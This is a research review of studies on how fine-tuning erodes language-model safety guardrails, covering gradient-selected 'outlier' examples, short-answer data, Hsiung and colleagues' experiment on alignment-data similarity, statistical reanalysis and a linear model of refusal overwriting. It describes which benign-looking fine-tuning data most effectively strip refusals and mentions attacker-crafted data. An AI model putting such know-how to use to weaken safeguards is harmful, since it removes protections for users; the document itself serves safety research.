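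They use gradients to identify outliers. Roughly, an example is an outlier if a training step on it would greatly change the model's error on that same example. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 such examples and had GPT-4 rate its answers to HEx-PHI prompts from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very harmful). The average rating was 3.47 after training on outliers from Alpaca and 3.71 after training on outliers from Dolly. With random examples, the averages were 1.13 and 1.21, about the same as the original model's 1.18. Examples selected with He and colleagues' gradient score had a similar effect to the outliers, with average ratings of 3.52 and 3.40.

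These figures come from a corrected version of the measure. In the first version, over 90% of the outliers had very short answers, such as "Four" for a Dolly question about the number of strings on a violin. Models trained on these examples also answered harmful requests in a word or two, which limited the practical harm, and they became much less useful in general. Guan and colleagues then adjusted the measure to favour longer answers. The new selection did more damage but left the models more capable.

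Training on short answers seems to be harmful in itself. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples drawn at random from those with answers of fewer than four tokens, it scored very high for harmfulness on the one category of prompts they tested. They suggest that refusals depend mainly on the first few words of an answer, which are the words that training on short examples changes.

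### Whether the two findings conflict

A group of examples can be outliers in a dataset and still form a tight cluster. Suppose that 90 of a dataset's 100 vectors point in one direction and the other 10 point in a direction perpendicular to it. Those 10 are outliers because each has an average cosine of only 0.1 with the dataset as a whole, but they form a cluster because their cosine with one another is 1. The very short answers in the first selection may have been like this, unusual for Dolly but similar to one another.

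The corrected selection is harder to reconcile with the idea that narrow data cause the damage, because Guan and colleagues describe it as more diverse. The five examples they print from Dolly cover basketball, Bronze Age Greece, the New Deal, a dialogue by Plato and a Henry Mancini record, but four of them are tasks based on a long passage supplied with the question, so they share a format. The paper does not report the average similarity among all 100 examples, which would show how varied the set is. If the set is varied, narrow data could still be one way to damage a guardrail, but they would not be necessary.

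The proposed explanations disagree more sharply about which examples are dangerous. Guan and colleagues consider them to be those far from what an aligned model usually handles, while under the overlap hypothesis they are those close to its refusals. Neither the outlier experiments nor the clustering test measured how far the selected examples lay from the alignment data, so the results do not settle the disagreement.

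The two explanations also use different kinds of distance. The size of an example's gradient depends heavily on how badly the model predicts the answer, but the cosine between representations does not take this into account. In this respect, the outlier result resembles the finding by Fraser and colleagues that answers new to the model do more harm than answers it wrote itself. A harmless example could be dangerous under both explanations if its representation is close to those of the refusals and the model assigns its answer a very low probability.

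## The experiment that varies the alignment data

Testing the overlap hypothesis requires control over the examples that teach a model to refuse. Released models do not provide this control, because few developers publish their alignment data. Hsiung and colleagues therefore aligned base models on safety examples they chose, so that they could swap the examples and see what changed.

### Building the aligned models

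Each aligned model is a base model fine-tuned on a mixture of 52,000 UltraChat conversations and safety examples, which are BeaverTails prompts with answers by Llama-2-7b-Chat. The team trained models with all 7,774 safety examples (13% of the mixture), with 5,000 (9%), with 1,000 (2%) and with none.

Hsiung and colleagues used only about a quarter of UltraChat, which saved time. To check whether this lowered the quality of the model's answers, they used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and had GPT-3.5 grade the answers from 1 to 10. Llama-2-7B scored 6.93 after training on 52,000 conversations and 7.06 after training on all 200,000, which took about four times as long. The team kept to 52,000 from then on so that only the safety examples would vary.

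The team trained High-Sim, Random and Low-Sim models with 5,000 safety examples and again with 1,000, naming each model after the subset used to train it to refuse. The High-Sim and Low-Sim subsets depend on the task, so each base model needs a separate High-Sim and Low-Sim version for every task. The paper reports starting scores for High-Sim and Low-Sim models as averages over these versions. Aligning a model took three epochs, or about ten hours on eight GPUs.

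### Four downstream datasets

The team then fine-tuned the aligned models on four datasets. Two have only 100 examples each. One is drawn from the list cluster in Alpaca, and the other consists of harmful requests with harmful answers, which Qi and colleagues had written to attack safety training. Hsiung and colleagues call both "harmful tasks" because of the damage they do, although the list examples contain nothing harmful. The other two datasets, Alpaca and SAMSum, are far larger.

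The small datasets involved much less training than Alpaca. Five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20 update the model's weights only 25 times and take about three minutes, while three passes through Alpaca in batches of 64 update them about 2,400 times. The learning rate, which scales each update, was also half as high for the small datasets.

In one comparison, using Llama-2-7B and Alpaca, the team ranked the 7,774 safety examples by similarity to Alpaca. It then trained three copies of the base model on UltraChat plus 5,000 of these examples. One copy got the most similar examples (High-Sim), one the least similar (Low-Sim) and one a random selection (Random). The team fine-tuned all three on Alpaca with the same settings and tested them on the HEx-PHI prompts. The High-Sim model gave unsafe answers to 44.67% of the prompts, the Random model to 41.33% and the Low-Sim model to 39.67%.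 If the test had 300 prompts, these are 134, 124 and 119 unsafe answers.

### Results for Llama 2

The table gives the harmfulness scores, in percent, for both sizes of Llama 2.

| Model and downstream data | High-Sim, 5,000 | Random, 5,000 | Low-Sim, 5,000 | High-Sim, 1,000 | Random, 1,000 | Low-Sim, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 21.67 | 21.67 | 21.33 |
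| 7B, lists | 74.33 | 72.67 | 71.67 | 78.33 | 77.00 | 76.67 |
| 7B, openly harmful | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 | 76.67 | 76.33 | 76.33 |
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 | 48.33 | 56.33 | 45.33 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 | 55.00 | 48.67 | 47.67 |
| 13B, before fine-tuning | 16.67 | 11.33 | 10.33 | 30.00 | 28.67 | 24.67 |
| 13B, lists | 70.33 | 69.67 | 67.33 | 78.67 | 73.67 | 71.00 |
| 13B, openly harmful | 80.67 | 78.33 | 76.33 | 89.33 | 84.00 | 77.67 |
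| 13B, Alpaca | 52.84 | 53.33 | 48.67 | 56.00 | 59.33 | 50.33 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.33 | 76.33 | 70.00 | 85.67 | 80.00 | 77.00 |

The Low-Sim model was safer than the High-Sim model after downstream fine-tuning in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on openly harmful data. The safety gap averaged 2.6 percentage points for the 7B model and 6.9 points for the 13B model. Part of the difference between the two sizes may predate downstream fine-tuning, because the 7B models were about equally safe beforehand, while the 13B High-Sim models were already less safe than the Low-Sim ones.

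Fine-tuning also had a far larger effect on the 7B model than the choice of subset did. With 5,000 safety examples, the Low-Sim model's score rose by 33 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca, while choosing Low-Sim over High-Sim changed the score by 5 points. After fine-tuning on openly harmful data, the 7B models with 1,000 safety examples all scored within a third of a point of one another.

Some of the 13B models kept no measurable benefit from their safety training. A 13B model trained only on UltraChat, with no safety examples, gave unsafe answers to 49.67% of the prompts after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Five of the six models in the 13B Alpaca row did worse, and the other, the Low-Sim model with 5,000 safety examples, did better by only one percentage point.

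### Results for Gemma 2 and Qwen3

Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba. They tested Qwen3 only with 5,000 safety examples. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the High-Sim model scored than the Low-Sim model after fine-tuning.

| Model and number of safety examples | Lists | Openly harmful | Alpaca | SAMSum |
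|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 1,000 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 5,000 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 1,000 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 5,000 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

All 20 gaps favour the Low-Sim model. The Qwen3 results are useful despite the model's size, because a safer start cannot explain them. Qwen3's Low-Sim models started out slightly less safe on average (12.3%, against 11.5% for High-Sim) but still finished safer on all four tasks.

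The largest gap in the experiment is 20 points, for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum with 1,000 safety examples, where the High-Sim model scored 88.33% and the Low-Sim model 68.33%. Before fine-tuning, the averages for the two kinds of model were only 2 points apart. The Random model scored 84.00%, so most of the gap is between Random and Low-Sim. In this case, avoiding the closest examples would have helped a little, but choosing the most distant ones would have helped much more.

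This gap is nearly twice the paper's headline maximum of 10.33 points. That figure matches the gap for the 13B model on SAMSum with 5,000 safety examples, which is the largest on Alpaca or SAMSum in the Llama results. Five comparisons elsewhere have larger gaps, including one with the 13B Llama model on openly harmful data (89.33% against 77.67%). The average gap over all 36 comparisons without added defences is 5.8 points, which is a better guide to what a developer might expect.

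The High-Sim and Low-Sim subsets of 5,000 examples overlap heavily, which should blur the comparison, while those of 1,000 share no examples. Across the four models trained at both sizes, the average gap is indeed somewhat larger with 1,000 examples (6.9 points) than with 5,000 (5.2 points), though Gemma-2-9B shows the opposite pattern. Oddly, after fine-tuning on openly harmful data, the Gemma-2-9B versions with 1,000 safety examples scored between 49% and 54%, while those with 5,000 scored 85% or more.

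### Where the random subsets fall

If damage rose steadily with similarity, the Random models would fall between the other two in safety, as they do in 27 of the 36 comparisons. In seven of the remaining nine, the Random model was the least safe of the three. Six of those seven are among the nine comparisons that used Alpaca for fine-tuning, so on that dataset, safety training on randomly chosen examples usually held up less well than training on the most similar ones.

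The Alpaca results only partly support the hypothesis. The most distant safety examples did best in all nine settings, but in most settings the closest ones did not do worst. Chance could explain some of this, or the Low-Sim subsets may protect the guardrail because they are varied rather than because they are distant from the task.

The Random models also allow a rough comparison between tasks, since their safety examples do not depend on the task. Hsiung and colleagues introduce Alpaca and SAMSum as stand-ins for harmless tasks with high and low similarity to the alignment data, apparently in that order. If overlap decided which task does more damage, Alpaca should have done more. With 5,000 random safety examples, it did so for three of the five base models:

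| Base model | Random model after Alpaca | Random model after SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.33% | 36.67% |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.33% | 76.33% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71.00% | 79.67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.33% | 63.67% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 73.7% | 51.3% |

SAMSum damaged the safety of the 13B Llama model far more than Alpaca did, and the reverse was true for Qwen3. The two datasets also differ in size and format, so this is not strong evidence against the hypothesis. But it suggests that a provider could not rank customers' datasets by risk using only their similarity to one alignment set.

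### Effects on usefulness

A model could appear safer because it had become worse at answering anything. To check for this, Hsiung and colleagues measured the models' usefulness after fine-tuning on the two ordinary tasks. For Alpaca, they used MT-Bench again. For SAMSum, they compared the models' summaries with 819 reference summaries using Rouge-1 F1, which measures word overlap.

Low-Sim alignment did not consistently make the models less useful. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model aligned with 5,000 safety examples scored 6.78 on MT-Bench with Low-Sim examples and 6.89 with High-Sim examples. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, its Rouge scores were 50.09% with Low-Sim and 50.31% with High-Sim. Across both Llama and both Gemma models, the Low-Sim version was more useful in eight of 16 comparisons and less useful in the other eight. There are no usefulness scores for Qwen3.

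These measures are fairly coarse. Word overlap with a reference summary gives little information about accuracy, and MT-Bench scores vary widely between models that should be similar. For example, with 5,000 safety examples, the 7B Random model scored 6.04 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, well below both the High-Sim and Low-Sim models. Still, the safer models do not seem to be safer because they lost general ability.

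### Adding two defences

Hsiung and colleagues also asked whether the choice of alignment data still matters when a provider protects the model during downstream fine-tuning. They tried two existing protection methods on Llama-2-7B, both of which mix safety examples into the downstream data.

SafeInstr adds ordinary safety examples, and the team added 10% to the two small datasets and 3% to Alpaca and SAMSum. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment adds safety examples that contain a secret trigger, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with safe answers. The model should then refuse harmful requests that come with the trigger. For this method, the team added 10% to the small datasets and 1% to the large ones.

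The table shows harmfulness scores, in percent, for the models with 5,000 safety examples.

| Downstream data | No defence: High-Sim | No defence: Low-Sim | SafeInstr: High-Sim | SafeInstr: Low-Sim | Backdoor: High-Sim | Backdoor: Low-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 74.33 | 71.67 | 69.67 | 58.67 | 62.67 | 58.33 |
| Openly harmful | 67.00 | 69.67 | 46.67 | 40.67 | 30.67 | 27.00 |
| Alpaca | 44.67 | 39.67 | 27.67 | 17.33 | 14.67 | 5.67 |
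| SAMSum | 39.00 | 35.67 | 4.33 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.33 |

The Low-Sim model was safer than the High-Sim model in all 16 comparisons with a defence, including those with 1,000 safety examples. On Alpaca, the gap widened from 5 percentage points without a defence to about 10 with SafeInstr, where the High-Sim model gave unsafe answers to 27.67% of the prompts and the Low-Sim model to 17.33%. These results are probably the best practical argument for choosing alignment data by similarity, because a careful provider would likely use such a defence anyway.

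However, the defences had much larger effects than the choice of subset. On SAMSum, adding SafeInstr to the High-Sim model lowered its score by about 35 points, while switching from High-Sim to Low-Sim without a defence lowered it by about 3. With either defence, all the SAMSum models in the table were safer than the same kind of model had been before downstream fine-tuning, when the average was about 7%. A provider who had to choose between selecting a subset and adding safety examples to the customer's data would do better to add the examples.

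Hsiung and colleagues describe the benefit of upstream alignment as "additive", and argue that alignment and defences together protect a model better than either does alone. Their results on Alpaca and SAMSum generally fit this, but their results on lists do not. A 7B model with no upstream safety training, fine-tuned on lists with the backdoor defence, gave unsafe answers to 14% of the prompts. The safety-aligned models, treated the same way, all gave unsafe answers to between about 54% and 64%. The model without upstream safety training was also safer than all the aligned ones when the defence was SafeInstr. The paper does not explain this, and it is hard to see why earlier training to refuse would make a model respond less well to a defence that teaches it to refuse.

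### Conclusions and stated limitations

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that safety training on examples similar to the downstream task "consistently leads to less robust safety behavior", and that dissimilar examples give protection beyond what existing defences provide. The direction of these effects fits their results well. Low-Sim beat High-Sim in all but one of the 52 comparisons, with and without defences, and across three model families. Their further claim that Low-Sim consistently beat Random has one clear exception and two ties. Their conclusion uses the word "substantially" to describe the added risk, which suits Gemma-2-2B, where the average gap was 9.9 points, but somewhat overstates the effect for Llama-2-7B, where it was 2.6.

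Hsiung and colleagues list several limitations in the published paper, in a section they added after the first version of June 2025. The models are reconstructions. One round of fine-tuning on a public dataset may not produce the same kind of guardrail as a company's private, multi-stage process, and companies may add other safeguards to a deployed model. The experiment cannot show whether a guardrail from reinforcement learning would depend less on the particular refusals in the training data or be just as fragile.

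The team also acknowledges that it tested few downstream datasets, all of them text. The results may not carry over to long conversations, to models that handle images, or to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. This limitation has grown more serious as developers have turned to agents, whose training data include tool calls and program output and may not resemble refusals at all. The other limitations the team mentions concern measurement: the choice of layer, the errors of automatic judges, and the computation needed to measure similarity at larger scales.

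The largest model in the experiment has 13 billion parameters, and the gap does not change steadily with model size. It grows from the 7B to the 13B Llama model but shrinks from the 2B to the 9B Gemma model, so the results give little basis for predicting the gap in much larger models.

### Replication

No independent replication is known. Every version of the experiment comes from Hsiung and colleagues, who followed the first version with a talk at an ICML workshop in July 2025 and the final paper at ACL a year later. The Llama and Gemma scores are the same in the 2025 and 2026 versions, so the later paper does not contain a second set of runs for those models. Its main new evidence is the Qwen3 results.

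*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) cites this work among a dozen or so studies of why safety alignment breaks so easily under fine-tuning. The closest related experiment is in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which also fine-tunes aligned models on 100 Alpaca examples and scores them on HEx-PHI. But that experiment selects the downstream examples by their gradients, and does not test whether a model retains more of its safety when it learned to refuse from examples unlike the task.

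A well-equipped group should be able to repeat the original experiment. The base models, UltraChat, BeaverTails and Llama-2-7b-Chat are all publicly available, and Hsiung and colleagues included a link to their source code when they submitted the paper for review. Fraser and colleagues found that changing the random seed alone can shift safety scores, so a small replication with several seeds would be more informative than a single run of the full experiment. Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum would be a good starting point because the model is small and showed the largest gap.

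## How much the experiment's numbers can show

Without added defences, Low-Sim alignment left models safer than High-Sim alignment in 35 of the 36 comparisons that Hsiung and colleagues published. The gap averages 5.8 percentage points, with a median of 5.0. These figures alone don't show how much of the gap would reappear if someone repeated the experiment, or how much of it comes from similarity to the task. The paper gives no error bars, so the standard errors, averages and ratios below are calculated from its published scores.

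### The error on a single gap

A standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the testers had picked other prompts of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for language-model tests. For a model that gives unsafe answers to a share p of n prompts, and for the gap between two models A and B tested on separate prompts,

$$\text{SE}(p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

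The published scores imply roughly 300 test prompts. With that many, a score near 40% has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the gap between two such scores has a standard error of 4.0 points. The High-Sim and Low-Sim versions of Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples finished 5 points apart on Alpaca. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −3 to 13 points, which includes zero.

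By this measure, 11 of the 36 gaps are statistically significant at the 5% level. Six come from Gemma-2-2B, four from Llama-2-13B and one from Gemma-2-9B. None of the 12 gaps for Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-0.6B is significant.

Only one comparison favours High-Sim, by eight answers (0.7 standard errors). Eight of the 35 gaps that favour Low-Sim are no larger. Gaps this small are hardly evidence for or against the hypothesis.

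Running many tests also produces some false positives. With 36 tests at the 5% level, one or two would appear significant on average even if the choice of subset made no difference. Dividing the threshold by 36, a strict and simple correction, leaves four significant gaps, all from models with 1,000 safety examples. Mandujano Reyes (2026) argues in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that such a correction should be combined with an adjustment for the fact that all the models answered the same questions.

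### Shared prompts

The second adjustment, a paired test, would probably help Hsiung and colleagues. Some harmful prompts draw an unsafe answer from almost any weakened model, and others from almost none. When two models answer the same prompts, this shared difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out in the difference between them. A paired test compares the models prompt by prompt, so only the prompts on which they differ affect the result.

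In the Alpaca example, the High-Sim model gave 134 unsafe answers and the Low-Sim model gave 119. The paper reports only these totals, which are consistent with very different patterns of disagreement between the two models.

| Prompts unsafe with High-Sim only | Prompts unsafe with Low-Sim only | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 1.3 points | 4.0 |
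| 30 | 15 | 2.2 points | 2.3 |
| 50 | 35 | 3.1 points | 1.6 |
| 81 | 66 | 4.0 points | 1.2 |

The bottom row shows what two unrelated models would produce. The gap becomes significant if the models disagree on fewer than about 60 prompts, which seems quite possible for two copies of one base model with the same downstream training. If the correlation between paired scores were 0.5, the value Miller uses in a worked example, about half of the 36 gaps, rather than 11, would pass the uncorrected 5% threshold. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can. Anyone with the models' individual answers could run the paired test without training any models.

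The grouping of HEx-PHI's prompts, by contrast, may make the results less certain. The prompts come in categories of 30, and a model that has stopped refusing one fraud request may well have stopped refusing others, so related prompts carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for such groups roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test but added only 10% on another. If the differences between High-Sim and Low-Sim had a correlation of just 0.05 within each category of 30, the standard error would rise by more than half. This matters when generalising to kinds of harm that the benchmark doesn't cover.

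More prompts would not correct a judge that misreads answers, a problem that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found with very short replies. Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines understate them by 40 to 60%. If that held here, the 4-point figure would become 7 to 10 points.

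### Single training runs

All these formulas treat the trained models as fixed, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to train new ones. Chance affects both rounds of each model's training, for example through the order of the examples. The published scores seem to come from one run each, because nearly all are multiples of a third of a point, which is what one prompt in 300 is worth. An average of three runs would usually fall between those multiples.

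The best available estimate of this noise comes from the 9-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found across five random seeds in their most variable setting. That spread suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points for one run and 5.5 points for the difference between two runs. If so, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the average gap Hsiung and colleagues found. But Fraser and colleagues' other settings varied less, and Llama-3.2-1B is a very small model, so 5.5 points may well be too high for this experiment.

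Part of that spread arises after training. Fraser and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned model repeatedly, with some randomness in its word choice, and the score changed from test to test. When asked to insult Asian students, one model produced a rebuke in one run and xenophobic abuse in another.

The size of the safety gap also depends on when fine-tuning stops. Hsiung and colleagues tracked the 7B models with 1,000 safety examples during fine-tuning on openly harmful data. The High-Sim model was 5.3 points less safe than the Low-Sim model after 15 updates and 3.0 points less safe after 20. In the main results, where training on these data should take 25 updates, the gap is 0.3 points.

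Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more useful than single runs of five models. Hsiung and colleagues chose single runs of different models, so they have evidence from several model families but no direct measure of noise. If training noise were as large as in the worst case above, a researcher would need roughly seven runs of each kind of model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.8 points, and about 26 to detect a gap of 3 points.

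A null test would measure the noise more directly. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes one that compares two samples from the same model, so no true difference exists. The equivalent here would be to align two models on different random subsets, fine-tune both on the same task and record the gap. A dozen or so repetitions would show how often a gap of 5.8 points appears when neither subset is closer to the task.

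### Thirty-six related comparisons

The consistency of the results is more impressive than any single gap. If the 36 comparisons were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 35 would favour Low-Sim in about one of every two billion experiments.

The comparisons are far from independent, though. The list examples come from Alpaca, so the safety examples closest to the list examples are probably often close to Alpaca too. For a given model and task, the High-Sim subset of 5,000 contains the whole High-Sim subset of 1,000. All the models learned to refuse from the same pool of 7,774 examples, and the same classifier judged their answers to the same prompts. If some refusals in the pool happen to be poor training for those prompts and also resemble ordinary instruction data, they would put the High-Sim models at a disadvantage in many comparisons at once.

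A more cautious calculation treats each base model as one observation. The average gaps are 2.6 points for Llama-2-7B, 6.9 for Llama-2-13B, 9.9 for Gemma-2-2B, 4.6 for Gemma-2-9B and 3.9 for Qwen3-0.6B. All five favour Low-Sim, which would happen by chance once in 32 experiments. The mean gap is 5.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 9. This still somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the five models are not fully independent. Two are Llamas, two are Gemmas, and all five share the safety pool and the test. The direction of the effect is probably real for this pool of refusals, but its size is quite uncertain.

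### Unequal starting points

A model that is safer after fine-tuning may already have been safer before it. Hsiung and colleagues state in a figure caption that the three kinds of subset "produced equally safe guardrails". That is true of Llama-2-7B and nearly true of Qwen3-0.6B, but not of the other three models.

In the table, a positive gap means the Low-Sim model was safer. The last two columns give the number of safe answers after fine-tuning as a share of the number before, averaged over the four tasks.

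| Base model and number of safety examples | Gap before fine-tuning | Average gap after | Safe answers kept, High-Sim | Safe answers kept, Low-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 47% | 49% |
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 45% | 49% |
| Llama-2-13B, 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 35% | 38% |
| Llama-2-13B, 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 32% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 31% | 36% |
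| Gemma-2-2B, 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 28% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 35% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 5,000 | −0.8 | 3.9 | 35% | 40% |

The average gap was already 3.9 points before fine-tuning, so it grew by only 1.9 points. It shrank in three of the nine rows. Most of the total growth comes from the row for Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples. Without that row, the average growth is 0.8 points.

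Subtracting the starting gap may overcorrect. When fine-tuning pushes every model towards a high harmfulness score, differences between them tend to shrink, so a gap that stays the same could still reflect a more durable guardrail. The share of its safe answers that a model keeps after fine-tuning allows for this. That share is higher for Low-Sim in eight of the nine rows, with an average of 43% against 37%. But this measure relies on the assumption that fine-tuning removes a fixed proportion of a model's safe answers, which nobody has shown.

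Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-0.6B largely avoid the problem, because their High-Sim and Low-Sim versions started within a point of each other. Low-Sim finished safer in 11 of their 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.0 points. That average is probably the fairest estimate of the effect on durability, though none of the 12 gaps is individually significant in an unpaired test.

The High-Sim and Low-Sim starting scores are also somewhat doubtful. They are supposed to be averages over the four task-specific versions, but all 16 scores for the Llama and Gemma models are multiples of a third of a point, which would rarely happen with averages of four scores. The team may have rounded them or reported a single version. Either way, readers cannot subtract the starting score of the model fine-tuned on Alpaca or SAMSum from its score after fine-tuning. Publishing those starting scores would help, as would a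 rerun that stopped each model's safety training at the same harmfulness score.

### Distance or variety

The models differed in safety before downstream fine-tuning, which suggests that the subsets differ in more than their similarity to the task. A set of refusals that covers only a few kinds of harm would probably produce a weaker guardrail. With 5,000 safety examples, the Random versions of Llama-2-13B and both Gemma models started within about a point of Low-Sim and at least 5 points safer than High-Sim. For these models, the examples most similar to the task were worse safety training than a random sample.

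The tight clustering of the High-Sim similarity scores doesn't by itself prove that the examples are less varied in content, since two refusals about unrelated crimes can be equally close to a task. But selecting the examples closest to a task does limit how varied they can be. If every vector in a subset has a cosine of s with the task's average direction, the average cosine between members of the subset must be at least s². That minimum is 0.64 at s = 0.8, so the examples have to resemble one another, but it is only 0.04 at s = 0.2, where their vectors can point in almost any direction.

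The Random models finished 4.0 points less safe than Low-Sim on average and only 1.8 points safer than High-Sim. Random subsets represent the entire pool, so they should have done well if variety explained the whole effect. This counts against the simplest version of the variety explanation, in which covering more kinds of harm is all that matters. It doesn't rule out other versions, because the Low-Sim examples might be more varied in representation space than a random draw, which would include many examples from the crowded region near the task.

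In eight comparisons, the Random model fell outside the range between High-Sim and Low-Sim. Sampling error could explain some of these, since three missed the range by less than a point. The largest miss was 8 points, for Llama-2-7B with 1,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on Alpaca.

A researcher could test whether distance or variety protects the guardrail by picking a tight cluster of refusals from the far end of the ranking and comparing it with the existing Low-Sim subset, which is just as far away but broader. If distance protects the guardrail, both sets should hold up about equally well, but if variety does, the tight cluster should fail as quickly as High-Sim. The two sets would need the same mix of harm categories and similar answer lengths. Studies that diversify safety data address the value of variety, but they don't hold distance constant.

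### Which dataset the experiment changes

Hsiung and colleagues keep the downstream task fixed and change the alignment data, so their results are evidence about which of several aligned models would best stay safe after fine-tuning on a given task. The hypothesis that led them to the experiment was that some harmless fine-tuning examples do unusual damage because they resemble the alignment data. They also warn that attackers could write fine-tuning data that imitates the alignment data. Testing either idea requires fine-tuning one aligned model on several downstream datasets.

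Such an experiment would start with a model whose safety data are known. The researcher would build perhaps five subsets of a large harmless collection, such as Alpaca and Dolly combined, with each subset more similar to the safety data than the last. The subsets should match in number of examples, answer length, format, internal variety and how well the model already predicts the answers, since each might affect safety by itself. The researcher would then fine-tune a copy of the model on each subset, with several seeds, to see whether harmfulness rises with similarity. Every run would start with the same guardrail, so neither differences in initial safety nor a poor set of refusals could explain the result.

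A cheaper test could use models of the kind that Hsiung and colleagues have already trained. Suppose that the harmfulness H of a model aligned on safety data A and fine-tuned on task T is roughly

$$H(A,T)=\alpha(A)+\beta(T)+\gamma\, s(A,T)$$

Here α is the general weakness of the guardrail that A produces, β is the damage that T does to any model, s is the similarity between the two datasets, and γ is the effect of overlap. The published comparisons keep T fixed, so β cancels but differences in α remain. Now take the High-Sim model built for the list examples, A₁, and the one built for the openly harmful examples, A₂, and fine-tune each on both tasks, T₁ and T₂. The quantity

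$$[H(A_1,T_1)-H(A_2,T_1)]-[H(A_1,T_2)-H(A_2,T_2)]$$

contains neither α nor β, only γ multiplied by a difference in similarity. If A₁ is simply a poor set of refusals, its model will do worse on both tasks and the result will be near zero. If overlap matters, each model should do relatively worse on the task that its safety data resemble. The two High-Sim subsets would have to differ enough for the contrast to mean anything, which the researcher could check by counting the examples they share. Fine-tuning on either of these tasks took the team about three minutes, so even dozens of repeated runs would be affordable.

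## Why overlap could erode refusals

Hsiung and colleagues hypothesize that safety examples similar to a fine-tuning task leave a weaker guardrail because the task and the refusals share internal features. Fine-tuning on the task would then overwrite weights that the refusals depend on. The only evidence they collected specifically for this hypothesis is one short series of scores taken during training.

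### The overwriting account

The account has four steps:

1. Safety training stores the tendency to refuse in a particular set of internal features.
2. If the downstream data resemble the refusal examples, both kinds of text activate many of the same features.
3. Each training step mostly changes weights connected to active features, so updates for the new task fall largely on the weights behind refusals.
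4. These updates reduce the error on the task and do nothing to preserve refusals. Over many steps, they overwrite what safety training stored.

The third step follows from the gradient of a linear layer, which is zero for every weight whose input feature is inactive. The first step is much less certain because it requires refusals to depend on a limited set of features, and that set to differ between a model aligned on close examples and one aligned on distant examples.

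The paper also suggests that a guardrail learned from a narrow range of examples is fragile because the model has overfitted to them. On this view, the guardrail's durability depends on how varied the refusals are rather than how far they are from the task. Hsiung and colleagues combine the two ideas in their hypothesis, and their results fit both.

The way the team measured similarity does not match the overwriting account. The ranking uses the hidden state at the last token of each answer, but whether a model refuses is largely determined in the first few words, where its hidden states depend mainly on the prompt. Two examples can have similar vectors at the end of their answers and activate quite different features at the start. If so, the ranking would reveal little about which weights the two examples share at the point where refusal is determined.

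### A linear example

A linear model can show when shared features do harm. Let the model's output for an input x be w·x, where a negative output is a refusal and a positive one is an answer. The refusal example is a unit vector a, and safety training has set the weights to w = −a, so the output on a is −1. The downstream example is another unit vector b, with a·b = r, and fine-tuning should bring the output on b to +1.

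Before fine-tuning, the output on b is −r, so the error is 1 + r. Gradient descent on the squared error moves w only in the direction of b, and it stops at

$$w' = -a + (1+r)\,b, \qquad w'\cdot a = -1 + r(1+r)$$

The table gives the final output on a, both for this case and for one in which b should also receive a refusal.

| Overlap r | Output on a when b's target is +1 | Output on a when b's target is −1 |
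|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.89 | −1.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.8 | +0.44 | −1.16 |

With a target of +1, the refusal on a weakens as overlap grows, and it turns into an answer once r exceeds about 0.62. Greater overlap carries more of the change on b over to a. It also makes the necessary change larger, because a model that refuses a also leans towards refusing b. With a target of −1, the refusal on a becomes stronger. Overlap therefore weakens the refusal only when the two examples require conflicting outputs.

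Openly harmful fine-tuning data conflict most clearly with safety training, because they pair the kind of request the model learned to refuse with an answer. Alssum and colleagues likewise treat harmful examples as causing a direct conflict in addition to ordinary forgetting.

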